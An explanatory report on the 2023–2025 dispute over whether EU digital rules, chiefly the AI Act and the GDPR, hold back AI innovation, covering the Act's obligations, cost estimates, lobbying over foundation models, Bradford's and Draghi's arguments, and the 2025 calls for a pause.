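# The debate over whether EU rules hold back AI innovation, 2023 to 2025

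## What the EU's rules require and how the dispute began

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its terms in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies and some governments objected that it would make AI more expensive to build and use in Europe than elsewhere, and so hold back innovation in a region that already had few large technology firms. Supporters answered that the heavy obligations covered only a small share of AI, that they protected people's safety and rights, and that customers would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it.

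The debate also involved three other EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use personal data, and national data protection authorities enforce it. The Digital Markets Act, which the Commission enforces, sets rules of conduct for "gatekeepers", the few very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. The Digital Services Act governs how online services handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations. The Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines under this act, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. Marcelin (2025) pointed out in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* that one company can fall under several EU digital laws at once, and each has its own deadlines, reporting procedures and authorities.

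### The structure of the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area such as hiring, credit, education or policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. Chatbots and deepfakes carry only transparency duties, which require that people be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Most AI systems fall outside these categories and face almost no new obligations.

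Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before putting it on the EU market, the company must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, check that its training data are relevant and representative, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must tell employers how accurate the software is and where it fails, and design it so that a person can oversee and override it. The company also needs a quality management system, with documented procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Companies do this themselves for hiring software, but an independent "notified body" must do it for some biometric systems and many regulated products. Finally, the company signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, registers the system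 in an EU database and keeps monitoring it after sale. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because they have no single use by which to classify them. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, although most open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer,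 though the Commission can change this threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce those for most high-risk systems. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, warned that countries were choosing different kinds of authority for the same job, and that a data protection regulator and a product safety regulator could interpret the same broad rule differently.

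The Act's original timetable ran in four stages:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards to work from by then. The Act sets broad requirements, such as that a high-risk system reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, turn these into technical specifications. Using the standards is voluntary, but a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company that doesn't must show that it complies, which is why Meyers expected much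 of the industry to adopt the standards.

The standards were late. *Making digital regulation work*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards, most of them due only at the end of 2025 or early in 2026, and estimated that a company needs six to twelve months to implement just one. On that schedule, many firms could not have been ready by August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed part of the timetable.

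### Forecasts of the cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the law was still a proposal. They come from a study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) based the estimates in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* on a reference AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour.

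For a system like the hiring software, the estimate was about 343 hours of work a year, or €10,977. A fifth of a full-time specialist added €12,800, security testing €5,000 and other purchases €500, bringing the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Robustness and accuracy was the largest item (€10,733), followed by human oversight (€7,764). Documentation, information for users and training data together came to €10,780. Renda and colleagues then adjusted for learning over time and for work that companies would do without any law, since they can't keep selling inaccurate software for long. This lowered the estimated annual cost to €18,629 by 2025, or 11% of the development cost.

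The quality management system was a separate and much larger cost. The estimate for a 100-employee company without one was €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and certify a first product, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. These figures came largely from one expert on health software at Philips, and they include outside audits that the final Act does not require for hiring software. Without the audits and the outside review of the product, the initial cost is roughly €125,000 to €225,000.

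In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, published a far higher figure drawn from the same study. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. A small business with turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

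The study's authors replied that September. Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, they wrote in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), although the main duties would fall only on high-risk systems, which they assumed to be 10% of the total. He had also made no allowance for what companies already did. The study's high-growth projections for the EU show how much each assumption matters:

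| Share of AI systems covered | Allowance for existing practice | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | Yes | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |

Nearly all of the thirteenfold gap comes from the share of systems covered. The 35% row scales the study's figures to a number Mueller gave in his own defence. He told Tech Monitor that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed, and called the Commission's 10% arbitrary. But the proposal listed particular applications, not sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide on admission, but not timetabling tools. Even if 35% were right, the cost would be far below €31 billion. The predicted €10.9 billion fall in investment looks no better supported. It equals Mueller's figure for annual compliance costs in 2025,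 so he appears to have assumed that compliance spending reduces investment by the same amount.

Mueller had a better case on small companies. CEPS objected that his €400,000 figure did not appear in the study and that he had probably added two of its figures together. Yet the study gives a first-year total of up to €401,450 for a company of 100 employees with no quality management system. For a company of 50, closer to the small business he described, the range is €216,000 to €319,000. Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had such systems and that counting the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Makers of medical devices may already have them, but it is harder to believe that a young software company does, and its first year of compliance could cost more than developing the product did. The study is therefore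 consistent with both a modest cost to the economy and a high barrier for some newcomers.

Both sets of numbers are forecasts. The study acknowledged that it had excluded outside legal advice, for which it found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour, and had not estimated the cost of delayed market entry. Most of the experts at its workshop thought €32 an hour too low for AI specialists. The law also changed afterwards. The 2021 draft required training data to be "free of errors", as ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) noted, but the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Industry's estimates did not fall, however. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the initial cost for a company of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000.

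### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

None of these estimates covered foundation models, as negotiators then called general-purpose AI models, because the Commission's proposal had no separate rules for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position that placed duties on every provider of a foundation model, however the model was used.

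Businesses responded within weeks. On 30 June more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, signed an open letter to the EU institutions (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission, the European Council*, they complained chiefly that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They expected disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw, leaving a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. They argued that too little was known about the risks of generative AI to write rigid rules for it. *More than 150 European companies say EU AI Act is a bad* (The Decoder, 2023) reported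 that they wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the detail to a body of industry experts.

Many of the signatories ran companies, such as carmakers and brewers, that would buy AI rather than build it. They were presumably worried about access to good foundation models and the price of using them. An executive of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring to build such models, also signed, according to The Next Web (2023).

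By November, some governments shared the objection. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that asked for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risk comes from how people use AI, not from the underlying technology, so the law should regulate AI's applications. The Commission's original proposal had followed the same reasoning.

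Accounts of how the governments reached this position prominently feature two companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral had Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, as an adviser and shareholder, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products instead of models. Aleph Alpha, a German developer in Heidelberg, made a similar case in Berlin and had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers that included SAP and Bosch. Both firms clearly wanted the outcome that the paper asked for. Their influence on it is harder to establish, because both governments also had industrial reasons to want a European competitor to OpenAI. Industry associations pressed the same point in an open letter quoted in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence” under EU AI*, arguing that only 3% of the world's AI unicorns, start-ups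 worth over $1 billion, came from the EU and that strict rules could stop new ones before they grew.

Parliament's negotiators refused to accept self-regulation. Their strongest argument concerned companies that build products on other companies' models. A small firm that builds a hiring tool this way cannot inspect the model's training data or repair its flaws, yet it would carry the full duties of a high-risk provider. If the model's developer had no obligations to such firms, a rule meant to spare European start-ups would leave many of them to pay the costs. Supporters of binding rules added that companies could ignore a code without penalties. They also disputed the cost of compliance. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of complying with Parliament's version to the total investment needed to build a model, which is the relevant comparison for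 companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of euros on one.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December, after three days of talks. The two-level regime described above was the compromise. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, while the three governments got light duties for most models, relief for open-source developers, and codes of practice that providers can use to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. The threshold also suited Europe's start-ups, since by outside estimates OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 FLOP while the models Mistral had released by then were well below it.

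French President Emmanuel Macron remained critical, complaining within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. His government withheld its support until February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. This angered some members of Parliament, who had heard throughout the autumn that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American technology companies. Parliament passed the Act on 13 March.

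## Bradford's argument that regulation does not explain Europe's technology gap

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024), a law professor at Columbia University, argued that Europe's digital laws were not the main reason it was far behind in technology. The article appeared in October, seven months after Parliament passed the AI Act. It rejected an assumption held by many on both sides of the debate over the Act, who agreed that strict rules reduce innovation somewhat and disagreed only about whether the protection justified the loss. Bradford accepted that the gap was large. By a 2020 estimate, European companies made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's seventy largest platforms, while American companies made up 73%. She concluded that the EU could keep its digital laws and concentrate on fixing other things.

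According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in early 2025 that the EU's digital rules had held back its AI industry. That May, House Democrats submitted Bradford's article for a hearing on AI regulation, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) includes the full text.

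### The case she set out to answer

The legal scholar Anupam Chander had made a detailed case against Europe's rules in a 2015 article, *How Law Made Silicon Valley*. He stressed that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and that the United States has no general privacy law. A young American social network could therefore host millions of posts without checking them, and use what it learned about its members to sell advertising, with little fear of lawsuits, while a European competitor that did the same took a larger legal risk.

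Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, reached a similar conclusion about privacy. He saw an "inescapable linkage" between the strength of privacy laws and the level of innovation in information technology. He wrote that if the whole world had followed the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon".

Technology companies usually argued that compliance costs hold back innovation, since money spent on lawyers can't be spent on research. Some also argued that regulation weakens the incentive to innovate. Oxera, a consultancy working for Amazon, predicted that the Digital Markets Act would reduce innovation overall. It expected large platforms to invest less and smaller rivals not to make up the difference, partly because the rivals would know that success could bring them under the same rules.

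### Her reasons for doubt

Bradford answered that the dates do not fit this account. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. The Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010, and the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act all came later. Europe had few digital rules when today's largest technology companies were young, yet no European equivalent emerged. One of those rules, the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, even protected platforms in much the same way as Section 230.

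This rules out the GDPR and later laws as the original cause of the gap, but it is a less complete answer to Chander and Zarsky, who wrote before the GDPR and blamed older law. Bradford describes the 1995 directive as weaker than the GDPR, but the more relevant comparison is with the United States, which had no similar law. The e-Commerce Directive also gave hosts less protection than Section 230, because they lost that protection if they knew about illegal content and did not remove it. The dates also cannot show whether the GDPR and later laws have widened the gap since 2018 or made it harder to close.

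Bradford also points out that EU enforcement has mostly affected American companies. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, €4.34 billion in 2018 and €1.49 billion in 2019, and few people think that Google stopped innovating as a result. She concedes that it might have innovated more without the fines. A bigger difficulty is that the critics worry about a different kind of company, so Google's survival is weak evidence about the companies that Europe failed to produce. Google reported spending "hundreds of years of human time" preparing for the GDPR, which a start-up with ten employees could not do. Bradford says that compliance is a greater burden for small firms, including many European ones, and that the GDPR may have strengthened the largest platforms.

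Her remaining argument is that without EU legislation, 27 countries would have passed 27 different laws, which would have been worse for a company trying to expand. This is convincing for privacy, where member states already had their own laws under the 1995 directive, but more speculative for AI. The European Commission predicted fragmented national rules in its impact assessment for the AI Act, and cited a German advisory body's proposal for a system with five levels of risk. But that was only a proposal, and some governments might never have passed an AI law.

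In March 2025, Zarsky reviewed the article for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend each other's work. He called it timely and found her reasons for doubt insightful, but added that each of them "can be countered".

### Four other causes

If digital regulation did not create the gap, something else did. Bradford proposes four causes:

- The EU's digital market is fragmented. A start-up that expands from Denmark to Spain meets a new language, new tax paperwork and often different consumer law. In 2015, cross-border sales accounted for only 4% of the digital services that people in the EU consumed.
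- Its capital markets are shallow. European start-ups have relied more on banks, which avoid risky companies. Between 1991 and 2000, institutional investors such as pension funds supplied 56% to 76% of venture capital in the United States, but only 13% to 34% in Europe.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and so do its attitudes. Founders who go bankrupt generally wait longer to be free of their debts than they would in America. In a survey from the early 2000s, 49% of Europeans said that nobody should start a business that might fail, compared with 37% of Americans.
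- It recruits too little foreign talent. In 2022, 42% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States and 12% in Europe. More than half of those in the United States were immigrants or foreign nationals.

Mario Draghi, whose report on the EU's competitiveness had come out the month before, blamed several of the same weaknesses.

All four explanations are plausible, but Bradford does not measure how much each one contributes, and she acknowledges that this would be hard to do. Critics of regulation infer that Europe's stricter digital laws are to blame for its weaker technology companies, while Bradford points to other differences between Europe and the United States. Comparing only two economies that differ in so many ways cannot isolate a cause. Studies of more countries help a little. On bankruptcy, for instance, the legal scholar John Armour compared the United States with ten European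 jurisdictions and concluded that harsh personal insolvency law discourages people from starting risky companies. Bradford also cites studies that found no such effect, including one of a Finnish reform.

Several of the causes Bradford gives for the gap are themselves forms of regulation. Investment rules largely keep European pension funds out of start-ups. German law taxed employees on stock options as soon as they received them, which made it harder for young companies to pay in shares. France added its own requirements on software updates and warranties. Bradford is defending the EU's digital laws, and someone could accept her defence and still believe that Europe regulates its businesses too much.

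Bradford sometimes traces the gap "predominantly" to the four causes, but in one place she makes the stronger claim that the link between strict regulation and a weak industry is "a perception, not a reality". Her evidence supports the weaker claim much better.

### Whether regulation can create innovation

Bradford also argues that regulation can produce innovation, relying on the Porter hypothesis, which the economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991 about environmental law. According to the hypothesis, a strict rule forces companies to re-examine how they make things. Some discover a better process or product, and the savings or new sales (Porter called them "innovation offsets") can exceed the cost of complying. The first company to find a solution may also be able to sell it in other countries that later adopt similar rules.

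One objection is that a company should not need a law to make it do something profitable. Porter answered that managers have limited time and information, and overlook opportunities until something forces them to look. This is surely true sometimes, but whether it is true often enough to offset a law's cost has to be checked case by case.

Bradford combines the hypothesis with the legal scholar Richard Stewart's distinction between market and social innovation. Market innovation means new products or processes that a firm can profit from. Social innovation benefits society in ways the firm cannot sell, such as cleaner air or, in her application, better privacy. A law can reduce market innovation and increase social innovation, or increase both.

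Her main example of both is Apple. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users for permission to track them. Users gained privacy, while Meta, which depended on the tracking data for its advertising, expected to lose billions of dollars a year. Meta's share price fell 26% in February 2022 after it disclosed the expected loss. Apple's own advertising revenue rose sharply, because it could still use data from its own devices.

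The example shows that privacy can be profitable, but it only weakly supports the claim that the GDPR made it profitable. Bradford says that Apple was pursuing a business strategy as well as responding to EU rules. The example also involves no European company. Apple is one of the American giants whose dominance she wants to explain, and it gained partly by denying competitors data that it kept for itself.

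Critics who say that regulation reduces innovation mean that it leads to fewer new products and companies. Counting better privacy as social innovation does not answer them. A fair assessment of the GDPR has to include privacy as a benefit, but that benefit does not show that no products or companies were lost.

CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) accepts Porter's argument that regulation can stimulate innovation, but only where firms can realistically develop or adopt an alternative technology or business model. Otherwise, regulation just makes existing activities more expensive. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, cites chemicals and green technology as sectors where strict rules helped European firms by rewarding their existing strengths. An AI start-up that needs large amounts of personal data may have no comparable alternative.

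Bradford writes that it is too early for definitive conclusions about the effect of AI rules. She predicts that companies might retrain their systems on smaller datasets for Europe and offer worse products there, but also that common rules could reduce legal uncertainty and that people might use AI more if they trusted it. The AI Act had been in force for two months when the article came out, so she had no results to report. The GDPR had applied for more than six years by then, so it offers a better test of her general argument.

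### What the GDPR studies measured

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. They then modeled how developers decide to launch apps and how users choose among them. They estimated that the law would eventually reduce both total app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third.

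The first two figures are counts of apps, while the last comes from a simulation. The exits are probably less worrying than the drop in launches, since many of the apps that disappeared may have been copies or had few users. If developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, halving the number of launches also eliminates some future successes.

In a reply for the University of Oxford (2022), the computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns disputed the link to the GDPR. They objected that the study had no control condition, lacked a key variable and probably overestimated the exits. If Google had tightened its own store rules around the same time, for example, apps would have disappeared for that reason too, and comparing the store before and after May 2018 could not separate the two causes. A control group is hard to find because the GDPR covers any app that offers its services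 to people in the EU, wherever the developer is. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain. The exit figures also do not measure the law's benefits. European apps became less intrusive after it, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that issued the study.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman did have a comparison group. In an article published in *Marketing Science* in 2021, they compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the EU and subtracts the change in the United States over the same period:

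effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

They found that the monthly number of EU deals fell by about 26% relative to the number in the United States. This figure measures a relative change in the number of deals, not the amount of money invested, so it does not show a 26% fall in European venture investment, as people often claim. If monthly deals rose from 100 to 111 in the EU and from 100 to 150 in the United States, the EU would have 26% fewer deals than if it had kept pace, even though its total had grown.

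The method works only if the two markets would have moved together without the GDPR. An American boom unrelated to privacy law would look like damage from the GDPR. The article's title also refers to "short-run effects", and investors may have hesitated only until they understood the new rules. Still, the result fits with James Bessen and colleagues' survey of AI start-ups. Young companies have few customers of their own to learn from, so they depend on data from others, which the GDPR made more expensive to obtain.

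In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues examined the cost of data using seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. After the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less data processing. The researchers estimated that firms were behaving as if data had become 20% more expensive on average. This estimate covers the cost of one input and does not measure how many products the firms failed to develop. Legislators also intended some of the reduction in data, since the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data they don't need.

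In his Jotwell review, Zarsky called the research on the GDPR and innovation inconclusive. Some studies had found less innovation in cutting-edge projects but more in work related to compliance. His assessment seems right for innovation as a whole, but the evidence on costs is stronger. Researchers using different data found that the GDPR made data more expensive and reduced activity among app developers and start-ups, although the exact amounts are open to dispute. Bradford cites some of this work and accepts that the law imposed "nontrivial costs", especially on small companies. She also admits that regulators brought few cases in the early years and often imposed modest fines, so that at worst Europe bore the costs of privacy protection without getting all of its benefits. She sees signs of improvement, such as the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in May 2023.

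These findings fit her account of how the gap began, but they are harder to reconcile with her advice that the EU need not change its digital laws to close it.

### AI products withheld from the EU

Since 2023, critics have often pointed to AI products that reached Europe late or not at all. These delays are real drawbacks, but companies and regulators mostly linked them to laws other than the AI Act.

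Several cases involved the GDPR. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. That June Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot, Bard, after Ireland's regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there in July. In June 2024 the same regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts. In response, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe, where a text-only version arrived in March 2025.

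Meta also announced in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It publicly blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but its specific complaint was about the GDPR and the use of Europeans' data for training. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released that September, barred EU-based companies from using the multimodal versions. This probably mattered more for innovation than the late release of a chatbot, because it deprived European start-ups of a free model they could have built products on.

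In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, in the EU because the Digital Markets Act's requirement to make the iPhone work with competitors' products could compromise privacy and security. EU users could try the features on Macs from autumn 2024 and got them on iPhones in spring 2025. The Commission had placed other Apple products under the law's strictest rules, but not the Mac's operating system.

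The companies' explanations deserve some scepticism, since Apple and Meta were campaigning against these laws at the time and benefited if customers blamed the EU. But they had little reason to avoid blaming the AI Act, which they also criticised. The Act's first provisions did not apply until February 2025, so it could have caused the earlier delays only if companies were already preparing for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known threat to leave Europe because of the Act in May 2023, when he said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

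## The Draghi report and the calls to pause the AI Act

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, to write a report on the future of the EU's economy. *The future of European competitiveness* came out on 9 September 2024. The companies that asked for a pause in the AI Act in 2025 cited it in support, although Draghi had not proposed a pause in it.

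### Digital rules in Draghi's report

Draghi wrote that the EU had around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. The second figure comes from his discussion of telecoms, where he used it to show that network operators face different national rules on matters such as cybersecurity and wiretapping. It is not a count of the authorities an AI company must deal with. The number of laws is also a poor measure of the burden because, as Bradford argued, a single EU law can replace 27 national ones.

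A comparison in the second volume of *The Future of European Competitiveness* has a similar weakness. Between 2019 and 2024 the EU passed around 13,000 acts, while the United States passed about 3,500 federal laws and 2,000 resolutions. But only 515 of the EU's acts went through its ordinary legislative procedure. Thousands of the others were technical measures like those issued by US federal agencies, which the American total appears to leave out. Draghi acknowledged that the two systems are too different to compare directly.

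Draghi's most specific complaint about the AI Act concerned the compute threshold for general-purpose models. He gave it as an example of precautionary law, which regulates companies' conduct before any harm has occurred, and noted that some state-of-the-art models already exceeded it. Legislators wanted to cover the most advanced models, so this shows only that the threshold worked as they intended. A better objection is that training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary models unless the Commission raises it. By outside estimates, Mistral had already crossed it in July 2024.

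Draghi called the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable", but warned that the two laws overlap and may be inconsistent. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, for example, has to assess the risks to them under both laws. The GDPR also differs between countries, because it lets member states write their own rules in 15 areas. National governments often add their own requirements, which Draghi called "gold-plating". Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. Draghi cited estimates that complying with the GDPR costs up to €500,000 for a small or medium-sized company and up to €10 million for a large one. The €10 million figure comes from a survey of what companies planned to spend.

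He concluded that the EU faced "an unavoidable trade-off" between strong safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. This is close to the choice that Bradford called false a month later. But Draghi also wanted to keep consumer standards as high as they were, and his remedies were fairly moderate:

- Coordinate the national "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, and review the main AI rules regularly, perhaps every three years.
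- Simplify the GDPR, especially for small companies, apply it in the same way everywhere and remove its overlaps with the AI Act.
- Exempt small companies from rules that only large ones are able to follow.
- Appoint a Commission vice-president for simplification, and spend at least the first six months of each Commission's term testing existing laws before proposing new ones.
- Estimate the cost of new laws with a single method, which Parliament and the Council would also apply to their own amendments.

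Cost estimates for amendments would have been useful in 2023, when Parliament added duties for foundation models that the Commission's cost study had not covered.

Regulation is one part of Draghi's explanation for Europe's weakness in technology, and probably not the largest. He put most emphasis on an industrial structure that had barely changed in twenty years, with carmakers still spending the most on research. He attributed America's lead in AI mostly to its giant cloud companies and its venture capital. In 2023 investors put an estimated $68 billion of venture capital into AI in the United States and $8 billion in the EU. He named three urgent problems for AI, cloud and quantum computing: finance, skills and access to a large single market. He included regulation under the last of these, as differences between national rules. His proposals for AI begin with computing power and a plan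 for using AI in ten industries, and those on the GDPR and the AI Act come later. In a survey he cited, start-ups named access to finance as their greatest challenge more often than regulation.

Draghi and Bradford therefore agree on much. Much of the burden he describes comes from 27 countries applying different rules, the fragmentation she listed among her four causes, and the remedy is more uniform EU law. They disagree about whether the EU's own digital laws make matters worse. His report cannot settle this because he did not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains.

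Draghi was blunter at the press conference than in the report. He complained that Europeans proclaim the importance of innovation and then "do everything we can to keep it at a low level", according to Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024), which ran under the headline "We are killing our small businesses". The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying of the EU's privacy and AI laws that "we are killing our companies". His report contains no finding that either law had put companies out of business, and the AI Act could hardly have done so because none of its duties applied yet.

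### The campaign for a pause

In January 2025 the Commission presented the Competitiveness Compass, a plan for its five-year term. Draghi's report directly inspired 90% of the plan's flagship initiatives, according to the European Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness*. The Commission promised to reduce the administrative burden by at least 25% for companies and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. It did not propose to change the AI Act's timetable.

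Some governments raised the possibility of delaying the AI Act in June. Out-Law News reported that Poland, which then chaired most meetings of the Council, had drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" for the Act. A "stop the clock" law postpones the start of legal duties without changing the duties themselves. The EU had just used one to delay its rules on companies' sustainability reporting. Czechia also asked for a delay to the AI Act.

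Start-up founders, including those of Synthesia (AI-generated video) and Lovable (software that builds apps from written instructions), soon published a letter also asking for a pause. Days later, on 3 July, a larger group called for a two-year "clock-stop" (Sifted, *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act*, 2025).

The July letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, which has invested in Mistral. The published copy has 58 signatories, including the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. Six signed for trade associations or the initiative. Early press reports gave lower numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), for example, counted 44 companies, so some people probably signed later.

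The later letter was milder in tone than the 2023 one, whose signatories had objected to the basic approach of Parliament's text. The new signatories praised Europe's "careful balance between regulation and innovation" but complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules were upsetting it. They still made a broad request, asking for a two-year postponement of both the duties for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due 30 days after the letter. Companies would use the time to prepare, and the EU would use it to simplify the rules.

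The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", and explained that the deadlines were set in the law, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission had little choice on general-purpose models, because it cannot suspend a law on its own, and Parliament and the Council would have had to pass an amendment within a month.

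The rules for high-risk systems were still more than a year away, and the Commission had not decided whether to seek a pause. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to do so if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*.

### The arguments for and against

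Supporters of a pause argued mainly that harmonised standards were missing. Without them, a company that sells hiring software has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate", probably with expensive legal advice, and an authority may later disagree and fine it. A large company can bear this risk more easily than a start-up, which may decide not to sell the product at all.

Many companies also did not know which authority would judge them. In September 2025, Kroet and Genovese reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that this was still unclear in most member states.

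These are good reasons to postpone the high-risk rules, but much weaker reasons to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, because developers of those models could show compliance through a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. The code was also late, published by the Commission on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. But the Act already gave developers another year before the Commission could fine them. On the day the code came out, Mistral, which had just asked for a two-year delay, announced that it would sign.

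The signatories wanted a fixed two-year pause and changes to the rules themselves, but the missing standards justify only a delay until the standards exist and companies have had time to apply them.

On 9 July, 52 civil society organisations, academics and other experts wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. In the *Open letter* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, they urged the Commission to focus on implementing and enforcing the law. They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and feared that "simplification" would remove hard-won protections. They had some reason to worry, since the companies' letter presented the pause as an opportunity to rewrite the rules.

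Opponents' most serious concern was for people whom AI systems would judge during a pause. A job applicant rejected by biased software can still rely on discrimination law and the GDPR, but must first suspect that something went wrong and then challenge the employer. The AI Act instead requires the developer to look for such problems before selling the software.

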